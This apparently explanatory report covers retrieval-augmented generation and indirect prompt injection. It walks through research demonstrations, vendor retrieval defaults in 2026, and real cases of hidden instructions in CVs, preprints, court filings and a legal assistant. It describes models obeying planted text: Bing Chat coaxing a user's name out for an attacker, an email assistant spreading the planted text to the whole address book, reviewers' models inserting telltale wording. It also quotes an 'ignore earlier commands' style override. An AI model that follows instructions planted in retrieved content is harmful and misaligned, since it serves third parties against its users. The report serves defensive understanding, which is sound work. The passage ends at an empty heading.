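# Retrieval-Augmented Generation by Default and Its Exposure to Indirect Prompt Injection

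## How retrieval puts other people's text into a prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in numerical parameters that its developer fixed during training, so on its own it has no access to yesterday's news or a company's files. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches outside text relevant to a request and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. That text often comes from people who are neither the user nor the operator (the company or developer running the system), and some of them may want the model to do things the user never asked for. In an indirect prompt injection, such a person plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and a model that later reads the text carries them out.

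### From corpus to prompt

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a text generator with about 400 million parameters to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, and the steps they followed are still standard.

The work starts before anyone asks a question. Software cuts the corpus, the collection of documents to search, into passages; Lewis and colleagues cut a Wikipedia snapshot of December 2018 into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A separate model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a question comes in, the system embeds that too and scores the passages by how near they lie to it. A common score is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding *q* and a passage with embedding *d*,

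$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lewis and colleagues used only the numerator, the dot product. The system keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores, which engineers call top-k retrieval. It then joins them to the operator's instructions and the user's question.

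Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how much she can claim for a hotel in Leeds. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers, but three will do here. Let the question be (0.8, 0.6, 0), and let the corpus hold the expenses policy at (0.6, 0.8, 0), a letter from a Leeds hotel at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the canteen menu at (0, 0.6, 0.8). All four have length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of products: 0.96 for the policy, 0.64 for the letter, 0.36 for the menu. With *k* = 2 the policy and the letter go through. The model then receives this context, the context being everything it gets for one response:

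| Text in the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| You are the staff assistant. Answer from the documents below and name the one you used. | The operator |
| Expenses policy: staff may claim up to £110 a night for a hotel outside London. | The finance department |
| Letter: our rooms cost £95 a night for corporate guests, breakfast included. | The hotel |
| How much can I claim for a hotel in Leeds? | The user |

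The right-hand column is for human readers. The model gets the left-hand column as one run of tokens. Labels usually show where each part begins, but they are tokens too. If the hotel had added a sentence to its letter telling any AI assistant to recommend the hotel over its competitors, the model would have received that sentence in the same form as the room price.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, give a compact notation for the whole procedure. With *Q* for the question, *D* for the corpus and *E*ₖ for the top-k selection, the answer is

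$$\hat{A}=\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q,\;E_k(Q;D)\big)$$

The answer depends on *D* as well as *Q*, so someone who can write to the corpus can alter the answer without changing the question or the model.

Operators accept this because the benefits are large. One is that replacing the document index updates the system's facts without retraining. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system about them using a Wikipedia index from each date. It got 70% right when both the index and the leaders dated from 2016 and 68% when both dated from 2018, but only 12% or 4% when the dates didn't match. A company can also put private documents into a corpus without training a model on them, and because the software records which passages it supplied, it can show them to the user as citations. Lewis and colleagues considered it an advantage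 that this kind of memory is "human-writable". In their broader impact statement, they warned about errors and bias in sources such as Wikipedia and about people using the generator for spam, but they did not mention that someone might write text to manipulate the system.

Deployed products have since moved beyond a fixed corpus. An assistant may search the web, open an attachment, read an inbox or take in another program's output, often without an embedding step. Retrieval in the broad sense means adding any content to the model's input at run time that the user did not type and the operator did not write.

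### Injection and its neighbours

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C traces the problem to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system, who types something meant to override or expose the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party with no access to the system, and the victim is often the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the recruiter may never see that line.

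Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection. A jailbreak tries to get content that the model's safety training makes it refuse, such as help with a crime. An injection may ask for something harmless in itself, like forwarding an email or praising a candidate, and the problem is who is asking. Planted text can also contain a jailbreak, in which case it is both an injection and a jailbreak.

The distinction from corpus poisoning with false facts takes more care, because the delivery route is the same. Lu and colleagues plant documents that contain no instruction whatever. In their running example the attacker wants a question-answering system to name the wrong actor as Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*, so the planted passage tells of newly catalogued studio contracts that correct the old cast lists. With one such document per question, and one answer counted for each,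 the systems gave the attacker's answer in 61% to 91% of cases across twelve pairings of question set and model. The corpora were small, from 115 to 9,139 genuine passages where the full collections hold millions, so the planted documents met little competition. Still, the result matters for anyone hoping to catch attacks by scanning for commands, since there are none to find. (Neither attack alters the model's parameters. That would be training-data poisoning, an older problem.)

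### The first full statement

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection as a class of attack. An attacker can plant text on a page that a search will find, email it to the victim, or get the victim to copy and paste it. The attacker can also hide the text, for instance in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. The researchers concluded that planted text could, at least in principle, bring about all the standard cyber threats (data theft, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and denial of service).

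Greshake and colleagues tested many kinds of indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, could read whatever page was open in the browser, so they opened pages of their own containing instructions invisible to a human reader. In one session, the chatbot persuaded a tester posing as a journalist to give a name, then offered a link that would pass the name to the attacker. The planted text specified this goal but not how to persuade the user. In a mock email client built on the same model, planted text in one message made the assistant forward that text to everyone in the address book. Another mock application had a long-term memory, where the instructions remained after a reset and took effect again when the user asked about the earlier conversation. Injection also worked on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, in small examples, but it was much less effective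 inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues also found that Bing Chat's filter checked only what the user typed, so it ended a session when a user entered a known jailbreak but let through the same kind of text from a web page.

These demonstrations show that the attack could work on systems that are now more than three years old. Greshake and colleagues planted nothing in public, out of caution, and did not measure success rates. They opened the hostile pages themselves or fed prepared content to mock tools, so they did not test whether a real search would have brought the text to a real user. They reported that the first version of their planted instructions often worked, but this is only weak evidence about systems in 2023.

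### Why the SQL comparison fails

Security engineers tend to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, and David C wrote his post to argue against that comparison. Websites use SQL to query their databases. If a site pastes a visitor's input straight into a SQL command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL into a name field and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The site sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's input separately, and the database engine will not execute that input, whatever it contains. This works because databases handle instructions and data differently.

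A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. According to David C, it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. The usual remedies, such as training a model to favour the operator's instructions or marking some passages as data, try to add that separation to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) similarly states that all tokens, whether from a user or a retrieved document, pass through one attention mechanism (the operation that lets each token's representation draw on the others). *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering that creates no "hard security boundary".

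David C calls the problem an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that an attacker with low privileges manipulates into making a request on the attacker's behalf. The CV-scoring model is an example because it can put names on a shortlist, and an applicant who cannot do so uses the hidden line to make the model do it. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model stays confusable however well it is trained, so operators should plan for the remaining risk and limit what a misled model can do.

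Models do register role labels, so "no distinction" is a little too strong if taken literally. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role labels (user, tool output and so on) and trained simple classifiers that could recover the label from the model's internal activations. But when a passage sounded like one role and was labeled as another, the classifiers mostly predicted the role it sounded like, so style had a stronger effect than the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak private data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

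*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) measured how well models keep the two apart, using 9,160 test items. The test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input, and a model that separates them well follows it only in the instruction part. None of the models in the study did so reliably. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) then built a separation into the architecture by rotating the embedding of every token marked as data, so that the same word has a different vector in a document than in a command. On models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, average attack success in single attempts fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of planted text and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. The change is small and requires no training against attacks, but it falls well short of stopping them all. It also relies on the surrounding software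 to mark which tokens are data. An email client can do that easily, but the study did not address general-purpose chatbots.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to prove that zero is out of reach for the standard design. Their starting point is a textbook result. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the smallest possible error in telling them apart from the model's internal representations is

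$$P_e^{*}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, is 1 when the two sets of representations never overlap and 0 when they are identical. Any overlap leaves some error. Single tokens certainly overlap, because "write" has the same vector whoever typed it. For the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in the surrounding context, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving it, so that step is open to challenge. Even if the assumption holds, the theorem rules out only a perfect guarantee. It doesn't limit how rare failures could become, and it doesn't apply to systems in which software outside the model decides what actions to allow.

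### Five premises

None of this makes a given product dangerous. A model that cannot reliably tell data from instructions does no harm to a user if no hostile text ever reaches it, or if nothing follows when it does. For indirect prompt injection to threaten ordinary users of a system, five things have to be true:

1. The system reads outside content by default.
2. Outsiders can write to that content.
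3. Text they plant there reaches the model's context.
4. The model acts on it.
5. The act has an effect that someone would mind.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter version, with two conditions, for the false-facts attack. A planted text must be retrieved for the chosen question (the retrieval condition) and must then lead the model to produce the chosen answer (the generation condition). The two can conflict, because a copy of the question would score very well on similarity but give the model no information. Attackers can tune their text to satisfy both, but the conflict is a good reason to keep the third premise separate from the fourth. If a laboratory test gives the text directly to the model, a high rate of obedience does not show how often the text would have been retrieved.

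The first two premises describe how a system is set up. The other three are matters of frequency, and for a single planted text they multiply:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{reaches context})\times P(\text{model acts}\mid\text{reaches})\times P(\text{effect}\mid\text{acts})$$

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. An assistant whose sole source is a handbook that only trusted staff can edit fails the second premise, so it hardly matters how readily its model follows planted text. An assistant that can write summaries but can't send or change anything is safer on the fifth premise, though not completely safe, because a slanted summary is itself an effect if the reader relies on it. Where all five premises hold, every ordinary use of the system is exposed, whether or not anyone is known to be attacking it.

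## Where retrieval is switched on by default

Product documentation helps a good deal in testing the first premise, that a system reads outside content by default. However, some people use the word "retrieval" to cover more of what an assistant does than others do, and vendors keep changing the settings.

### The narrow sense and the broad sense

In the narrow sense, retrieval means the design that Lewis and colleagues described, with the operator's corpus held in a vector database, which is built to find nearby embeddings quickly. In the broad sense, it covers anything that neither the user typed nor the operator wrote. Most of what office assistants do now is retrieval only in the broad sense.

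| Case | Narrow | Broad | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant searches a staff handbook in the operator's vector database | Yes | Yes | This is the textbook design |
| A user uploads a supplier's PDF and the software puts all of it into the context | No | Yes | No search takes place, but the supplier wrote the text |
| The model decides to search the web | No | Yes | The operator built no database, and strangers wrote the pages |
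| A tool returns a calendar entry | No | Yes | Whoever sent the invitation wrote the entry |
| The assistant recalls a saved memory | Usually no | Yes | Software adds text from an earlier session |
| A coding assistant opens a file in a project | No | Yes | A colleague or outside contributor may have written it |
| A chatbot gets only the operator's instructions and what the user types | No | No | Nobody else contributes text |

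Saved memory is the hardest of these to classify, because it may come from the user's own words. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources that the assistant's memory can draw on, depending on plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. "Memory" therefore includes custom instructions, which fall outside even the broad sense because the user types them, as well as details that come from whoever sent the user an email.

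The distinction between an uploaded PDF and a user's message is also unclear. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), ChatGPT has turned any paste of more than 10,000 characters into an attachment on those plans, and one click turns it back into message text. A long contract can therefore count as a file or as part of the user's message, even though the other side's lawyer wrote it either way. Similarly, the plain chatbot in the last row has no retrieval only as long as its users type their own words, and people often paste emails into chatbots.

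A change to ChatGPT's connectors in 2026 shows how the narrow sense can mislead. In June 2025, OpenAI introduced a "synced" Google Drive connector that indexed an organisation's documents in advance and searched them by meaning, much as Lewis and colleagues did with Wikipedia. In August 2026 it disabled the syncs that individual users had set up, and by mid-October it had retired the administrator-managed ones. ChatGPT now opens supported Google Drive files live. A company using the narrow sense could record that its assistant had stopped using retrieval for Google Drive, even though the assistant could still read a document that an outside client had shared with an employee.

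The broad sense covers nearly every useful assistant. That breadth is right for injection, because the risk depends on who wrote the text and hardly at all on how the software found it. The narrow sense still matters for a later premise, because a planted passage has to outscore other passages to be retrieved from a vector database, whereas a file pasted in whole doesn't have to be ranked at all.

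### What "on" means

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that apps, which OpenAI used to call connectors, are on by default in ChatGPT Business. This makes apps such as Gmail and Google Drive available to employees, but ChatGPT cannot open an employee's mail or files until she links her account.

Once a user has connected an app, she does not need to choose it again. When OpenAI brought Gmail and Google Calendar into ordinary Enterprise and Edu chats in August 2025, it told users that ChatGPT would refer to them automatically whenever they were relevant. In June 2026 it added a permission setting whose default lets ChatGPT read from connected apps without asking. Under that default, ChatGPT asks only before an action that could have a meaningful effect outside the product, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. This protects the user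 against some harmful effects (the fifth premise), but it does not keep planted text out of the context (the first), because ChatGPT has already read the text by the time it asks.

Web search can run without the user asking for it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, ChatGPT may search when a question would benefit from current information, writing its own queries and answering from the results. It can also use memory in those queries, for instance by adding the user's location to a question about restaurants.

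Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is more cautious in chat. According to its *Enabling and using web search*, an owner of a Team or Enterprise account must first enable search for the whole organisation, and members can then switch it on when they start a chat. But Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks, is on by default, according to *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Anthropic states that the agent's built-in browser is also on unless an Enterprise customer has turned it off. The browser's safeguards include a permission prompt before Claude acts on a new site and a blocklist of high-risk sites. Even so, an administrator who checked only the search setting would wrongly conclude that Cowork, like chat, also starts without web access.

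Atlassian sells software for tracking projects and sharing documents. Its *Manage web access for Rovo* states that Rovo, its assistant, can search the web and read public web pages by default, in addition to using the organisation's approved material and connected third-party apps.

### The settings in late 2026

The table shows the default state of each path and who can change it. "Undated" marks help pages with no fixed date. The memory settings for ChatGPT Business come from OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, and the settings for tasks that an incoming message can start come from OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*.

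| Product | Path | At the start | Who can change it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | Apps | On, though each user links their own account where an app requires one | Administrators | OpenAI, undated |
| ChatGPT Business | Memory | Not stated | Each user for themselves, owners for everyone | OpenAI, undated |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Apps | A selected set on in new workspaces, newly added apps generally off | Administrators, role by role | OpenAI, undated |
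| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Web search | Not stated; once on, the model may search unasked | Owners and administrators, also by role | OpenAI, undated |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Improved memory | On after about two weeks' early access unless an administrator opts out | Administrators, and users for themselves | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Uploaded files | Left to the user | Owners control whether ChatGPT reuses stored files automatically | OpenAI, June 2026 |
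| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Tasks that an incoming message can start | Off | Owners and administrators | OpenAI, undated |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Web search in chat | Off | An owner first, then each member | Anthropic, undated |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Cowork | On | Owners | Anthropic, undated |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Cowork's browser | On, unless an Enterprise customer has turned it off | Owners | Anthropic, undated |
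| Atlassian Rovo | Web search and public pages | On | Organisation administrators | Atlassian, undated |
| Bare model API | Any | Nothing until a developer adds it | The developer | |

Several vendors make exceptions for regulated customers. Cowork and its browser are off by default in organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. OpenAI leaves improved memory off in its Healthcare and Regulated workspaces.

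The bare API in the last row is the exception to the first premise. It lets a developer's own program send text to a model and get text back. The program assembles the whole context, so the model reads outside content only if the developer adds a search tool, a document store or a file reader. Developers seldom leave the API bare, though, because a model that can't access a company's data is of limited use to that company. The recruiter's CV-scoring tool from the previous section exposes the model to strangers' text just by inserting each applicant's CV into a prompt, without search or a vector database.

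A company can also learn little about what its developers have built from its office assistant's settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise admin quickstart* notes that ChatGPT workspaces and API organisations have separate memberships and permissions. An administrator who turns off web search for staff in ChatGPT should not assume that it is also off in an application built by the company's developers.

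So the first premise, that retrieval is on by default, holds fully for Rovo and for Cowork's browser. In ChatGPT Business, retrieval is available by default, but it can read an account only after an employee links it. ChatGPT Enterprise is harder to classify because a new workspace starts with some apps on, and OpenAI does not state whether search is on by default. In Claude's ordinary chat, web search is off until an owner and then a member turn it on. These are only three of many vendors, and their defaults differ too much to predict another vendor's.

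*Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) uses industry adoption trends to argue for the importance of RAG systems. Adoption determines how many people the risk affects, but not whether a particular product meets the first premise. Readers also can't infer adoption from a default, since a company may leave dozens of apps enabled that no employee has ever linked. OpenAI has shown administrators counts of tool and connector use since May 2026, and these are more useful than a market survey for judging one company's exposure.

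### What switching off leaves on

Administrators can reverse most of these defaults, but an "off" setting may cover less than they expect. Atlassian warns that turning off Rovo's web access may not block a connected tool, because connected apps have their own settings. OpenAI's web search switch covers ChatGPT and the custom assistants (GPTs) that members build inside the workspace, but not GPTs from third parties. In some regulated ChatGPT workspaces, OpenAI replaces live search with cached or indexed web pages, and this may be on by default. Using a cached page helps prevent leaks by avoiding a live request to the site, but the page's content still comes from an unknown author.

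Access can also depend on an employee's roles, and one employee can hold several. On Anthropic's Claude, no custom role can grant a feature that is off for the organisation. Under the system OpenAI introduced in August 2026, an employee generally has a permission if any of their roles grants it. According to OpenAI's search guide, however, a single role set to "off" blocks the employee from web search. These rules could both be true if search is an exception, but an administrator who applied the general rule to search would then predict the wrong result for any employee whose roles have different search settings.

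### How the settings change after launch

A customer's settings can also change without the customer touching them. At OpenAI, this most often happens when an early-access period ends. In September 2025 OpenAI released shared projects, which let colleagues pool files and instructions. The feature was off for four weeks, then came on for everyone unless an administrator acted. Improved memory followed the same pattern in June 2026, with about two weeks' notice for Enterprise customers. ChatGPT Work, an agent that researches and acts across connected apps and files, was released the same way in July. In September OpenAI announced an assistant inside Microsoft Word, with access on by default from 1 October, though a company's Microsoft 365 administrator must also allow the add-in.

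If nobody changed an eligible Enterprise workspace's OpenAI settings between May and October 2026, the workspace would have gained a memory that draws on past chats, an agent that can read across linked accounts, and permission to use ChatGPT in Word. OpenAI published each change in advance, and administrators could refuse all of them, but the changes took effect unless they did.

Defaults can also differ between customers on the same plan, depending on when they signed up. In November 2025, connectors were off by default for Enterprise customers. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces now start with a selected set of apps enabled, while existing workspaces keep the settings they had. The current help page describes the defaults for new workspaces, so older customers have to check their own console to see which apps are enabled.

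Vendors still leave some features off by default. When OpenAI gave its Google and Microsoft apps the ability to write as well as read in March 2026, it left the new abilities off until an Enterprise administrator enabled them. It was similarly cautious with tasks that an arriving Gmail or Slack message can start, and with Computer History, which brings context from a user's other apps and websites into ChatGPT. Anthropic has kept a similar restriction on web search for longer. An earlier version of its *Enabling and using web search* described a preview for paying users in the United States, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet only, which an owner had to enable on Team and Enterprise accounts. The feature now runs on many models, and an owner still has to enable it on those accounts.

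Users also change the settings themselves, within the limits an administrator has set. Linking an account takes a minute, and products encourage it. Anthropic offers organisations a shared search project that appears starred in every member's sidebar once it is enabled. The project includes guided steps for connecting Slack, Google and Microsoft 365, and a reminder that more connections give more comprehensive results. Content can also come from outside the organisation. An employee who joins a ChatGPT Business workspace can irreversibly merge a personal account into it, including its memories. An assistant in a new workspace may then draw on memories formed long before the company had any control over what the account could read.

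The change is least visible when suppliers add an assistant to software that a company already uses. Since September 2026, Enterprise customers have been able to add ChatGPT to Slack and Microsoft Teams, where it can use any company information an administrator has connected and reply in channels that several people read. Someone has to set up that installation. By contrast, Rovo now reads the public web for Atlassian's cloud customers unless an administrator changes the setting, even though those customers may have chosen their software years ago to track projects. OpenAI advises its administrators to review their settings regularly and audit which apps are enabled. That advice is sensible for any such product, but a company that reviews AI systems only when it buys them may not know that it has an embedded assistant to audit.

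## Uploaded files and multimodal documents

The files users upload to an assistant are often written by other people, though they are easily mistaken for part of the user's message. A recruiter uploads applicants' CVs, a buyer uploads suppliers' offers and invoices, a lawyer uploads the other side's contract, and a journal's reviewer uploads a manuscript whose authors want it accepted. People often want help with a document because they did not write it, and its author may stand to gain from what they decide. For tasks like these, the second premise (that outsiders can write to what the system reads) holds automatically.

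The third premise, that planted text reaches the context, is also easy to meet. When a product includes the whole file, the planted text doesn't have to outrank other documents. Some products split very long files into passages and search them, but a planted passage then competes only with the rest of the same file. The attacker can also usually guess the request. For example, a job applicant knows roughly what an employer will ask about a CV.

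### From the page to the model

A PDF stores a page as a list of drawing commands that specify each character's position, font, size and colour. A viewer follows these commands to display the page, but text-extraction software usually keeps only the characters, so white letters on a white page come out exactly like black ones. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to exploit this. With an ordinary PDF editor, an applicant can match the text's colour to the background, shrink it to about one point, place it off the page or behind another element, or put it in a layer that the extraction software reads but the viewer does not show. Website owners were already using white-on-white text to influence search engines 25 years ago, as Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something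 SEO Has Known For 25 Years*.

Files also contain text that is not on the page. A word-processor document can carry comments and tracked changes, a slide can have speaker's notes, and a PDF has metadata such as a title and keywords. The law firm Mintz (2026) warns employers that applicants may hide instructions in a CV's metadata. Some converters pass this material to the model and others drop it, and users seldom know which kind a product uses.

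A scanned page is stored as a picture, so software needs optical character recognition (OCR) to turn it into text. OCR works from what is visible, so it misses white-on-white text but can pick up words that a person would skip, such as a pale watermark or the small print on a photographed label. Many scanned PDFs also have an invisible text layer behind the picture, which makes the scan searchable. That layer doesn't have to match the picture, so a file that looks like an ordinary scan can contain different text in its text layer.

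Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can read the words in a scanned page, photograph, chart or screenshot without separate text extraction. The software often shrinks a large image first, so the model may get a different picture from the one the user saw. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each small block. Reducing an image from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, and its height in proportion, keeps one pixel in sixteen. Someone who knows which pixels will be kept could in principle change only those, so that words are hard to notice at full size but clear in the small version. Methods that average neighbouring pixels make this harder but don't rule it out.

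Software commonly transcribes the speech in audio and video files and gives the model the transcript, so everyone who speaks in a recorded meeting adds text to the model's context. People at the meeting would notice if someone read out an instruction to an AI assistant, but the user who asks for a summary often wasn't there and may not know about it.

Some models take in sound directly, and an instruction to them need not be audible as words. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* by making small changes to pictures and recordings. When a user asked about the file, two open models of the time, LLaVA and PandaGPT, either gave a reply that the attacker had chosen or followed the attacker's instruction in later turns. The researchers computed the changes from the models' own parameters, which an outsider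 cannot do with a closed commercial product. Their work is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that a person can inspect a file closely without finding the instruction hidden in it.

### CVs

The best count of hidden text in real documents comes from Zhang and colleagues, who examined 196,682 de-identified CVs from the recruitment-software company hireEZ. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs, over 17 months, and 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems, over six and a half years. The researchers used two detectors. The first flags text that is tiny, close to the background colour or leaves almost no visible marks when displayed, then has a language model judge whether it looks like deliberate manipulation. The second gives a vision model the displayed page and the extracted text and asks what appears only in the text.

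About 1% of the CVs contained hidden injections. The share spiked in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number of CVs with injections kept growing because people sent in more CVs.

More than 90% of the injections in these CVs consisted only of data, such as lists of skills or invented experience, although Duke University's announcement of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, describes the CVs as containing hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues count such data as prompt injection, but it is closer to the false-facts attacks of Zou and colleagues. Counting only instructions would lower the figure to at most about one CV in a thousand.

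Applicants may have good reason to prefer false data to injected instructions. *ResumeShield* (2026) explains that many screening systems first sort a CV into structured fields and then score those fields. An invented skill can reach the scoring step through the skills field, but an instruction to the model may be lost before then because it belongs in no field.

Explicit instructions do appear, however. People Matters, citing Business Insider, reports that Paul Lee, the chief executive of a captioning company, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job. The text instructed AI systems to ignore earlier commands and classify the applicant favourably.

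None of this shows that hidden text has got anyone hired. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *В 1% резюме нашли скрытые prompt-инъекции* (2026), notes that the hireEZ data did not include hiring outcomes and that the researchers chose not to test the attack on a working recruitment system. Some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text.

Laboratory work gives some idea of the possible advantage. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied self-promotional text that adds no new qualifications in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. According to *ResumeShield*, controlled experiments show that such text improves an applicant's ranking when the candidates are of similar quality and few others use it, but the benefit collapses once the practice is widespread. The practice is still rare, at 1% of CVs.

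### Research papers and their reviewers

In June 2025, people found hidden prompts in preprints on arXiv, a public server for research papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such manuscripts. Ten contained instructions for an AI reviewer to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of strengths for the reviewer to praise.

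*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of these prompts on a language model. The model did not follow the request to leave out weaknesses. Its review was positive, but it also rated the paper very highly when the researchers removed the hidden prompt. Without that comparison, the attack might have appeared to work.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview, cites other studies in which hidden instructions did raise ratings and reduce the number of weaknesses that several review systems reported. It also describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points, and a search for hidden text would not detect such rewriting.

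*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which Wharton researchers had models grade 72 student essays and 72 research papers out of ten, with and without an inserted demand for full marks. In roughly 40,000 trials, the demand raised scores from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark. Gemini 3 Pro was the most susceptible of the three, and its scores on the longer papers rose by more than 10 points when a wordy demand appeared at the beginning or in the middle. Scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by almost 20 points on average.

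Newer models have replaced all of these, and the demands were simple and in plain text, so the figures don't show what a carefully designed attack could do. The three stronger models mentioned the planted text in only 1.4% of trials, so even when a model marks a paper fairly, the teacher or editor using it will rarely learn that the author tried to cheat.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the same technique to catch reviewers. Some of its 2026 reviewers had agreed to a policy that banned language models, while others were allowed to use them. The organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out. Library Learning Space (2026) describes how this hidden text prompted a language model given the PDF to put telltale wording into the review. ICML requires most submissions to have an author who also reviews, so it could penalise reviewers by rejecting their own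 papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (ICML, 2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers had broken the rules they had accepted.

The Transmitter quotes Atito, who calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Shah, who led the ICML effort, considers the prompts feasible and says researchers strongly supported the strategy.

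ICML's result is also the best evidence from ordinary use that injection through uploads works. Hundreds of reviewers gave a PDF to an assistant of their choice, the model followed the invisible text, and the reviewers submitted the output. The result doesn't provide an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model that ignored the instruction, or deleted the inserted wording themselves. The request was also harmless, and a model might add an odd phrase more readily than it would change its verdict on a paper.

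### Court filings

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group filed a motion containing instructions, in tiny white text, for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone working for the court noticed that the filing had too much white space. The court ordered the plaintiff to explain himself, and he hid more messages in later filings, including a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip. He described the original instructions as an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages as a joke.

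Judge Walter Spader Jr. did not believe the plaintiff. On 6 August, he withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically, so the plaintiff must now file on paper. Berman (2026) quotes the ruling at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect on any decision. The judge punished the attempt itself, which he compared to communicating with the court behind the other side's back.

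This attack failed at the first of the five premises because no AI system was reading the file. It might also have failed at the fourth. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, a Russian account of Koebler's story, adds that his publication uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This was a single test, and ChatGPT did not mention the hidden text until asked.

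Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes a May 2026 case in Brazil in which two lawyers hid instructions for a labour court's AI to treat their filing lightly and not to challenge the attached documents. The court's system, Galileu, detected the hidden text and kept it from the model. The court fined the lawyers about US$16,000, a tenth of the sum at stake, and referred them to the bar.

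Mondaq considers a third case the most serious. In December 2025, researchers from the security company PromptArmor tested Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers made by vLex. They hid text in a document, disguised as a quotation from a witness. When asked for the document's direct quotations, Vincent reproduced the planted text, and a fake vLex login screen appeared over the chat. Anything the user typed there, including a password, would have gone to the attacker. Lawyers routinely upload documents from opponents, which could contain such text. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

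### Poisoned pictures

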